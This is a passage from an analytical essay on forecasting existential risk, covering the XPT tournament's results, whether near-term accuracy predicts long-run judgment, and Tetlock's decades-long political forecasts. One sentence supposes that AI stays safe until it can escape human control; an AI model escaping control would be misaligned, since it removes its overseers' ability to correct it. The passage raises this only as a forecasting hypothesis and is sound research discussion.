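4. Participants read the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could revise one last time.

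Every participant had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024) that each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. His team had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

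The rewards were necessarily weaker for distant questions, and no prize depended on what happens by 2100. Clancy (2023) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, and rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on some questions.

### What the two groups predicted

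The table shows median estimates for 2100. Catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts specialize in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
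| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts' probability estimates were about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. The groups' agreement on natural causes counts against the idea that the gaps in the other rows arise simply because experts exaggerate every small probability. Karger pointed out that geologists and astronomers have a long record of impacts from which to estimate a base rate. The groups gave nearly the same answer where such a record existed, but differed by a factor of seven or eight where it didn't.

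However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. A general sense of how fragile the world is may therefore have contributed to the disagreement, along with views about particular technologies.

Clancy's report shows how much can depend on which group a decision-maker believes. He weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help people engineer deadlier viruses. The annual extinction risk he derives from the experts' tournament answers is 140 times as high as the one he derives from the superforecasters' answers. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold is far higher.

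### How the near-term forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Institute scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each deadline separately. It reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

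Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

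Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions make the mechanical rules hard to beat and favor people who expect little to change, whether from good judgment or habit. A person with that habit would have scored well in 2025 and would probably also give a low estimate of extinction, so even a strong relation between accuracy and low estimates would have been hard to interpret.

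The largest surprises were in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened. The first three rows cover language models' scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
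| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

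### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Institute then compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. The Institute concludes that near-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run assessments to believe.

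The Institute compared forecasters' near-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, because no one can measure accuracy about 2100. The result therefore doesn't prove that near-term skill is useless for long-run forecasting. As an invented example, suppose the right estimate of some risk is 1 percent. Accurate near-term forecasters all answer between 0.5 and 2 percent, while inaccurate ones range from 0.01 to 30 percent, with as many too low as too high. The typical estimate is the same in both groups, so accuracy could have no correlation with the estimates, even though the accurate forecasters are much closer to the truth.

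Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing how widely estimates vary within each quarter. If the most accurate participants agreed with one another more closely than the others did, that would be only weak evidence for the forecaster route, because people with similar training can share a mistake.

Noise is another reason for caution. Someone who answers a few dozen questions can score well or badly by luck, and many participants answered only some of them. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects stable differences and not luck. An unreliable score weakens any correlation, according to the formula

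observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that accuracy and risk estimates have a true correlation of 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.4, and the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.32, or about 0.17. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would fail to find a significant correlation about 40 percent of the time.

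With the same reliabilities, a stronger true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.28, and a study with 169 people would detect it more than nine times in ten. The result is therefore decent evidence against a strong relation between accuracy and beliefs, but weak evidence against a modest one. The Institute found the same thing for several risks, but this adds little because estimates of different risks were highly correlated, so these were largely repeat measurements of the same people's general level of worry.

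The participants were also all proven forecasters or specialists, who differed from one another far less than they differed from the public. Such a narrow range tends to shrink correlations further. A government therefore can't use the null result to decide whether to prefer a skilled forecaster's view of extinction to a randomly chosen citizen's.

It does matter for the more practical proposal of using near-term scores to decide between skilled people who disagree. The 2025 scores have so far not shown whether 1 percent or 6 percent is the better estimate of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, but they may help only modestly. In the illustration above, doubling the number of similar questions would raise the reliability of the accuracy scores from 0.4 to 0.57, but the observed correlation only from 0.17 to 0.20.

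### Whether the AI results favour the experts

The experts did better than the other group on AI, the subject on which the two groups disagreed most about extinction, but the overall scores don't show this. One could argue that the experts' AI forecasts should count for more than their hydrogen forecasts, and that a government should therefore move its own estimate towards their 3 percent.

The likelihood ratio roughly measures the strength of this evidence. For the mathematics test, the experts gave what happened a probability of 21.4 percent and the superforecasters 9.3 percent, a ratio of 2.3 in the experts' favour. The ratios for the other three questions are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models drove most of the results, so a participant who underestimated it would have done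 badly on every question. If the four results amount to a single observation, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1. The experts were badly surprised too, since on average they gave what happened a probability of only about a quarter.

Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would be evidence about how fast AI improves, and the two groups disagreed much less about that than about extinction. The tournament defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the median dates for its arrival were 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters, both decades before 2100.

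Suppose the typical superforecaster gave advanced AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and saw no risk of extinction from AI without it. Her overall estimate of 0.38 percent would then imply a risk of about 0.48 percent if advanced AI arrives. If the 2025 results convinced her that advanced AI was certain to arrive, her overall estimate would rise only to about 0.48 percent, less than a sixth of the experts' figure.

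She might revise further if she thought fast progress was itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation. The tournament's participants discussed this, and Karger said the less worried ones were more confident that people would learn to align AI systems and would choose not to use risky ones. AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. None of the four AI results is much evidence about regulation or economic growth.

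The climate results suggest that the AI experts' success may have been partly luck. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, because they know the promising research and meet the people doing it. That tendency would have made forecasts more accurate in AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate in climate technology, which moved slowly. Two fields are too few to tell whether the AI experts had insight or a professional bias that happened to match events. The climate experts' errors about hydrogen are also only indirect evidence against the AI experts, who were probably mostly different people.

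The AI results are therefore a fair reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI progress over the next few years, but a much weaker reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk. One of the questions for 2030 should add to the evidence. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

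### Agreement about the near term

Scores can help show which of two rival camps is more accurate only if the camps make different predictions about events that can be scored, and in the tournament they often didn't. In the published account, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. A commenter on the 2023 announcement quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. This agreement is compatible with the gap between experts and superforecasters on the AI tests, because it compares people grouped by concern rather than profession, and because only some of the 45 indicators were about AI.

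Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and who do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed. A forecaster will soon look foolish for an absurd answer about next year, but not for one about 2100. On this explanation, near-term scores are a poor guide to long-run forecasts. Forecasters who score well on the indicators are careful partly because they know their answers will soon be checked, and they lack that incentive on long-run questions.

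The proponents could offer another explanation, that AI will remain fairly safe until it becomes capable enough to escape human control, and that the danger will then rise steeply. Even a perfectly disciplined forecaster who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Similarly, the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main influence on the future than about events before 2030.

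Forecasters could agree about the short run and disagree about the long run either because their general dispositions differ or because they hold different theories about AI, so this pattern doesn't favor either explanation. The correlation between their estimates of different risks fits a general disposition slightly better, because a belief about AI escaping control gives no direct reason to fear nuclear war. But this is only weak evidence, since a person could think that AI will make both pandemics and wars more dangerous.

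Organisers might learn more by asking about dates in between. Fear of embarrassment is the better explanation if estimates become extreme at the point where participants stop expecting to see a score, while the theory about AI is the better explanation if they become extreme around the date when each participant expects AI to pass some threshold.

### Scoring very small probabilities

The groups also disagree about probabilities so low that the results of an ordinary number of questions can't show which group is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.38 percent chance and another gives it 3 percent, like the two groups' medians for extinction from AI. If the event does not happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower forecast is 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.027. For the ratio to reach 20 to 1, none of about 112 independent events with those forecasts could happen, because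 1.027 to the power of 112 is about 20.

In practice it would take longer, because some of the events will occur even if the lower forecast is right. Each occurrence favours the higher forecast by 3 / 0.38, or about 8 to 1. Organisers would therefore need about 160 questions on average to reach 20 to 1 if the true probability was 0.38 percent. They would need about 80 if it was 3 percent, because the occasional events would then provide much of the evidence.

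By 2030, the tournament's own questions about disasters will add almost no evidence about whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate. According to Clancy's summary, the median superforecaster gave a 0.25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2030, and the median expert gave 1.22 percent. For non-engineered pathogens, the figures were 0.5 and 1 percent. If neither disaster happens, the two results together will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.015 to 1.

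Organisers could instead write a few hundred questions about unlikely events of many kinds, such as a rare volcanic eruption or the collapse of a large bank. This would test whether a person can tell a 0.4 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, which questions with answers between 10 and 90 percent do not. Organisers would still have to assume that someone who judges eruptions and bank failures well will also judge extinction well.

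Such a test is worth running because people seem to be very bad at stating small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." A commenter on the Institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that he expected it to be smaller among experts, who already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the groups.

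### The objection that no track record can help

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these estimates. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster has no similar past cases from which to estimate long-run existential risk. We can learn very little from the extinction of other animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will build a superhuman AI and lose control of it. She also has no reliable theory of technology and politics from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers partly do for asteroids by relating the size of impacts to their frequency. She can therefore only offer her own judgment and ask people to trust it because of her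 record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't justify this trust.

One of their reasons is that skill may not transfer. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her, because elections are nothing like alien landings. They think extinction from AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. The comparison is persuasive for elections, but indicators drawn from AI research are at least closer to extinction from AI. Trusting accurate near-term forecasters on long-run risk requires showing how close those indicators are, and the XPT results don't show this.

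Narayanan and Kapoor's other main reason is that ordinary scoring rules hardly penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so if the true risk of some disaster is one in a million, G overestimates it ten-thousandfold. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is impossible to detect in practice.

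These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck in which questions each one received. In a tournament, F and G can answer the same questions, which cancels most of that luck. Their forecasts differ only on questions with true probabilities below 1 percent, where F's average advantage is about 0.0025 in logarithmic score and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.05. About 1,100 of these questions would give F a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead. A tournament with questions spread evenly over all probabilities would need about 110,000 questions to include that many, but organisers could ask mostly about unlikely events.

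Detecting G's habit would be hard but probably not impossible. Writing 1,100 independent questions about rare events would be a large project, and real forecasters would differ in many other ways that add noise. The objection is sound for the scores that exist today, because 38 questions, many of them about trends, are far too few.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that logarithmic scoring encourages inflated estimates, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They conclude that someone who is unsure should answer near the top of her range. But a proper score doesn't reward inflating an estimate. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, her best answer under either scoring rule is the average, 0.505 percent. This is proportionally much closer to the top of her range than to the bottom, but it is the probability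 she believes once she allows for her uncertainty.

Their better argument is that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Attendance figures for effective altruism meetups suggest that this self-selection affected the experts more than the superforecasters. Extinction forecasters would not discover a shared bias from outcomes, as election forecasters would within a few elections.

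Clancy and Karger come closest to a reply, though neither was answering the essay. Clancy calls the XPT forecasts the best that anyone could feasibly produce, because many people with relevant knowledge or good forecasting records spent dozens of hours on them and had incentives to do well. He thinks anyone who wants to use other numbers should have to explain why. Karger argues that governments can't avoid forecasts, since a politician who says that AI needs regulation because it could kill everyone has already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter. Karger would prefer people to state their assumptions as numbers, so that others can say where they disagree and researchers can track how opinion changes, as economists have tracked inflation expectations for decades.

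These are good reasons for collecting the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasting as academic work. They also accept that it may help private decision-makers. They object to governments imposing burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, based on estimates that no one can justify to those people. Clancy and Karger show that the alternatives may be no better, but that doesn't make the estimates reliable. The participants' estimates also vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

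Karger partly agrees that forecasters need to give reasons. He told Rodriguez that policymakers will struggle to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and that this partly explains why American intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts that had proved accurate. A forecaster who explains how she reached 3 percent gives a government something to examine, even if nobody can score her answer. But if her explanation is good enough to persuade people, her near-term score matters less.

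### Whether good forecasters stay good

Trusting accurate near-term forecasters on long-run risk also assumes that a person's accuracy lasts. Economists are well placed to test this because central banks have surveyed the same professional forecasters about growth, inflation and unemployment for many years, and the actual figures always become available later.

The findings conflict. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2024) describes a test that D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan applied to the American survey in 2012. Within each round of the survey, they randomly reassigned the forecasts among the forecasters, then calculated each forecaster's average score. Repeating this many times showed how much scores would differ through luck alone. The best real forecasters did not stand out from the lucky ones in the shuffled data, although a small group was reliably bad.

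Hounyo and Lahiri objected in 2023 that shuffling destroys important connections in the data. A recession surprises nearly all forecasters at once, and forecasts that cover overlapping periods share errors. Hounyo and Lahiri used a method that preserves these connections and found lasting differences in ability throughout the ranking.

Rich and Tracy studied the European Central Bank's survey and also found that forecasters are not interchangeable. Their method compares each person's error with the average error of the whole group in the same period:

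person's error = *a* + *b* × average error

The constant *a* is the person's advantage or handicap, which is the same in every period, and *b* measures how much the person's error changes when forecasting gets harder for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna has *a* = −0.2 and *b* = 1.3, while Ben has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7.

| Period | Average error | Anna's error | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|
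| Calm | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Volatile | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Rich and Tracy found that some participants were relatively accurate when the economy was calm and others when it was volatile, and that most of the ranking changed as conditions changed. A study that covered mainly calm years would therefore produce a different list of the best forecasters than a study that covered a crisis.

Their results partly support relying on accurate near-term forecasters. They treat each combination of a quantity and a horizon, such as growth one year ahead, as a separate target. People who did relatively well in calm or volatile periods on one target tended to do so on the others. Some individual strengths therefore carry over between subjects and between the survey's horizons, though these horizons are very short compared with the distance to 2100.

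However, the accuracy that carries over partly reflects how well a forecaster is suited to certain conditions. The XPT questions that resolved by 2025 mostly resembled calm periods, since a forecaster could do well by assuming that trends would continue. Extinction would be an extreme departure from trend. If forecasters of catastrophe resemble forecasters of the European economy, many of those at the top of the 2025 ranking could be people who do best in calm periods, and the ranking would not reveal this. Organisers could look for forecasters who do better in upheaval by separately scoring the questions on which nearly everyone was surprised, such as those about AI. They would need many more surprises than the tournament has produced so far, from several unrelated fields, to distinguish a person who copes well with upheaval from one who always predicts it.

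## How accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

Surveys of professional economists rarely cover more than the next few years. The most direct evidence on longer horizons comes from forecasts of world politics that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the 25-year forecasts, which came due in 2013 and 2022, with the same people's 5-year and 10-year forecasts.

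### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The long-range questions were a sideline to a larger project on expert judgment, most of whose questions covered the next five years or less. Thirteen people answered them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each time, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a new frontier between Russia and Ukraine. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

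Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly. He wanted questions that were neither impossible to answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, nor obvious, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. Five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in "yes" within 25 years: Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds, and India in the 1988 round, the only one that asked about it. Nine of the 40 borders changed.

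Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked on nuclear weapons professionally. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated people with different specialities.

The table shows average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, half what they would be on the 0-to-2 scale. The baseline is a forecaster whose forecast for every question is the share of questions that ended in "yes". No one could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

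| Subject and horizon | Share ending in "yes" | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts clearly beat the non-experts. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to the rest, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. When experts put a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts, so their advantage didn't come simply from being quicker to raise the alarm. Expertise made no difference on questions about borders.

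Forecasters' errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some of the growth on borders comes from more borders changing in 25 years than in five, rather than from a loss of skill. The baseline's errors grow for the same reason, so the forecasters' lead over the baseline is a better measure of their skill. On borders, their error was about a third smaller than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25.

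A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, uses the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that doesn't depend on how common the events are. AUC is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
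|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear, non-experts | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders | 0.86 | 0.75 |

By this measure too, accuracy fell faster on border changes, where expertise gave no advantage even at five years. Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks that some subjects have more regular causes than others. A country needs certain materials, engineers and a strong enough motive to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can track these. Borders change for many unrelated reasons. When the causes are regular, knowing them helps at five years and still helps at 25.

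The political scientist Paul Poast gives a similar reason in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. Nuclear programmes are so technical that someone who only follows the news will misread their progress and overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon. A border dispute is easier for an outsider to understand.

If this is right, tournament organisers could guess how long accuracy will last on a subject by checking whether specialists beat generalists on one- or five-year forecasts. Where specialists do better, organisers would expect accuracy to decline more slowly. But the evidence for this comes from only two subjects, so it is a hypothesis for later tournaments to test.

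### How much the 25-year scores reveal

Most of the events that the 25-year forecasts got right happened early. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a forecaster who expected this in 1997 got credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the five nuclear declarations came within ten years of the forecast. The exception was North Korea's 2006 test, which came 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, and only four experts took part in that round. The evidence that experts can foresee a new nuclear power more than ten years ahead therefore comes from one country and four experts.

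The experts also deserve credit for correctly expecting certain countries to stay non-nuclear for 25 years, though many of these forecasts were fairly easy. Four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, so forecasters had more late events to miss, which may partly explain why their accuracy fell faster on borders. Researchers could check this by scoring years 11 to 25 separately. A forecaster who gives an event a 20 percent chance within ten years and a 40 percent chance within 25 implies a 25 percent chance that it happens in the later period if it hasn't happened in the first ten years.

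The published comparison is between groups, but the forecaster route requires the correlation, across individual forecasters, between accuracy at five years and accuracy on much later events. With 47 forecasters and few late events, any estimate of that correlation would be very imprecise.

A few different historical events would also have changed the results. The experts gave Iran a 52 percent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, slightly more than the non-experts did, and it had not done so by 2022. If Iran had become one, the experts' lead would have grown a little, but if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, the lead would have shrunk. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

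The study shows that accuracy need not fall to chance within 25 years, contrary to some sceptics' claims. That removes one objection to the idea that near-term accuracy carries over to long-run risk. But the nuclear forecasters could learn from earlier nuclear powers, and the requirements for a bomb were well known. Forecasters of human extinction have no earlier cases to study, and they disagree about what would cause it.

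### Estimates of nuclear war up to 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Here are the average answers of the experts on proliferation and of everyone else.

| Horizon | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

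No one had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts have scored better so far. But their better score doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' estimates for 2097, because those are almost the same. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that they can't use what they know about forecasting skill to reduce uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. In the XPT, near-term accuracy was also unrelated to people's estimates for 2100.

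Some of the convergence may come from an arithmetic error. If the danger stays constant, a probability *p* over 25 years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ over 100 years. The experts' 11 percent becomes 37 percent, close to the 40 percent they gave, while the non-experts' 18 percent becomes 55 percent, well above their 42 percent. This check is rough because it treats each group's average as one person's opinion and assumes a constant danger, which forecasters need not believe in. But on the other questions too, most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance in five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct formula.

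Questions about the next year don't test whether forecasters can convert an annual risk into a long-run one. A forecaster who correctly judges that a risk is 0.1 percent a year should put it at about 7.5 percent over 78 years. If she puts the 78-year risk at 1 percent instead, her one-year scores won't reflect the mistake.

The experts' good score depended on there being no nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. If one had broken out, their average logarithmic penalty would have been 3.21, worse than the non-experts' 2.63. On a question about one rare disaster, the forecaster who gives the lowest estimate scores best as long as the disaster doesn't happen.

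### Theory-driven experts and older forecasts

Expertise does not always slow the decline in accuracy. Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgment distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas. According to Karger and colleagues, Tetlock found that accuracy fell fastest among hedgehogs making five-year forecasts within their own speciality. He thought the long wait for an answer made them feel less accountable and encouraged them to follow their theories instead of the data.

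The proliferation experts may have avoided this because they did not rely on one theory. A common theory at the time held that insecure states will arm themselves if they can. It implied a high risk for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which had dangerous neighbours and the necessary industry. The experts gave these countries 25-year probabilities of 1, 5 and 5 percent, while non-experts gave 7, 10 and 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues infer that the better forecasters also considered domestic politics and international sanctions.

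The arguments for high estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on theory. An expert could be right about the theory, but neither her credentials nor a good score on one-year forecasts would show that she can use it to forecast decades ahead.

Tetlock has said that his experts' accuracy declined toward chance at five years. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked the scores in the 2005 book and found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect. He also looked at an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project, in which superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. He thinks these results are compatible with a slow decline beyond one year, but they can't establish it.

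Muehlhauser hoped to learn more from forecasts published decades ago but found this difficult, for seven reasons he lists. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that there would be 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could settle it differ substantially.

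Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so no one can calculate a proper score for them. Usually there is no simple baseline to compare them with, so a long list of correct forecasts may only mean that the questions were easy. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody seems to have planned to check. Few studies had a design that could show which methods improved forecasts. It is also unclear how much results from one kind of forecasting apply to another, such as the forecasts a foundation makes about its grants.

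We can't tell from the published record how fast accuracy usually falls. Anyone can collect examples of brilliant or foolish predictions, and either collection will look persuasive.

### Why long-range forecasts can look better than short ones

Two public websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, hold forecasts that volunteers have made over many years. PredictionBook's records are more useful here because they show each person's forecasts and include more questions that took over five years to resolve. The table covers 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people. On the table's scale, a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

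| Time until the answer | Predictions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

People's forecasts appear more accurate for the distant future than for the next few months, probably because the questions differ. Many short-range questions concern close contests such as elections, while many long-range ones ask whether something striking will happen by a certain date, and the answer is usually no.

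An invented example shows how this can reverse the trend. Suppose that forecasts of both kinds of question get worse as the horizon lengthens.

| Kind of question | Brier score one month ahead | Brier score five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close contests | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Striking events | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If close contests make up 80 percent of the one-month forecasts but only 10 percent of the five-year forecasts, the average scores are 0.152 at one month and 0.114 at five years. The lower average makes the five-year forecasts look better overall, even though they are worse for each kind of question. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. On the real websites, too, forecasts of any one question tend to improve as the date of its answer gets closer.

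PredictionBook's users also gave more extreme probabilities on the longer-range questions, which suggests that they found those questions easier. Practised forecasters did much better than beginners, but the mix of users was similar at each horizon, so differences in who answered probably don't explain the pattern.

Comparing forecasts made at different dates on the same question removes most, but not all, of this problem. Metaculus opened in 2015, and an early question about whether something would happen by 2050 can have resolved by now only if it happened. The long-range questions that researchers can already score therefore include too many events that happened early and leave out the questions that are still open.

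PredictionBook's users overestimated how often things would happen, and the bias grew with the horizon. This doesn't necessarily mean that estimates of extinction are also too high. The users chose their own questions and may have preferred to ask about exciting events that seem more likely than they are, whereas participants in the XPT answered questions that the organisers had chosen.

### An advantage that reversed after five years

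Economic forecasts avoid most of these selection problems, because forecasters predict the same quantities every year. Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, examined forecasts that Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research made between 1992 and 2023, looking up to ten years ahead. He compared them with several statistical models, including simple ones that predict a figure from its own recent values.

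The institute beat the models on inflation at nearly every horizon. It also beat them on economic growth in the short to medium term, but beyond about five years the models were more accurate. Someone who had looked only at the first few years would have trusted the institute's long-range growth forecasts too much.

The reversal came at about the horizon where the institute's overestimates of growth became statistically significant. Dixon thinks the institute may still have had useful information about the distant future but made its forecasts too optimistic. If so, it could correct them by subtracting its usual error. Unexpected crises don't fully explain the reversal. When he left out the major crisis years, the most elaborate model lost its advantage over the institute, but the simple ones kept theirs.

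The institute could find this bias because it had decades of results. Forecasters of extinction could have the same kind of bias, in either direction, small at one year and large at fifty, but they have no past errors they could use to estimate and correct it.

### The assumed rate of decline

No one has measured the rate of decline for existential risk, so Karger and colleagues had to guess it. In symbols, their formula is

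long-run accuracy = short-run accuracy × *d* ^ √years

Accuracy here means improvement over a forecaster who knows nothing. The paper's assumed constant, *d*, is 0.75 when feedback comes only from events and 0.9 with reciprocal scoring.

| Years ahead | Accuracy left if *d* = 0.75 | Accuracy left if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 53% | 79% |
| 25 | 24% | 59% |
| 78 | 8% | 39% |

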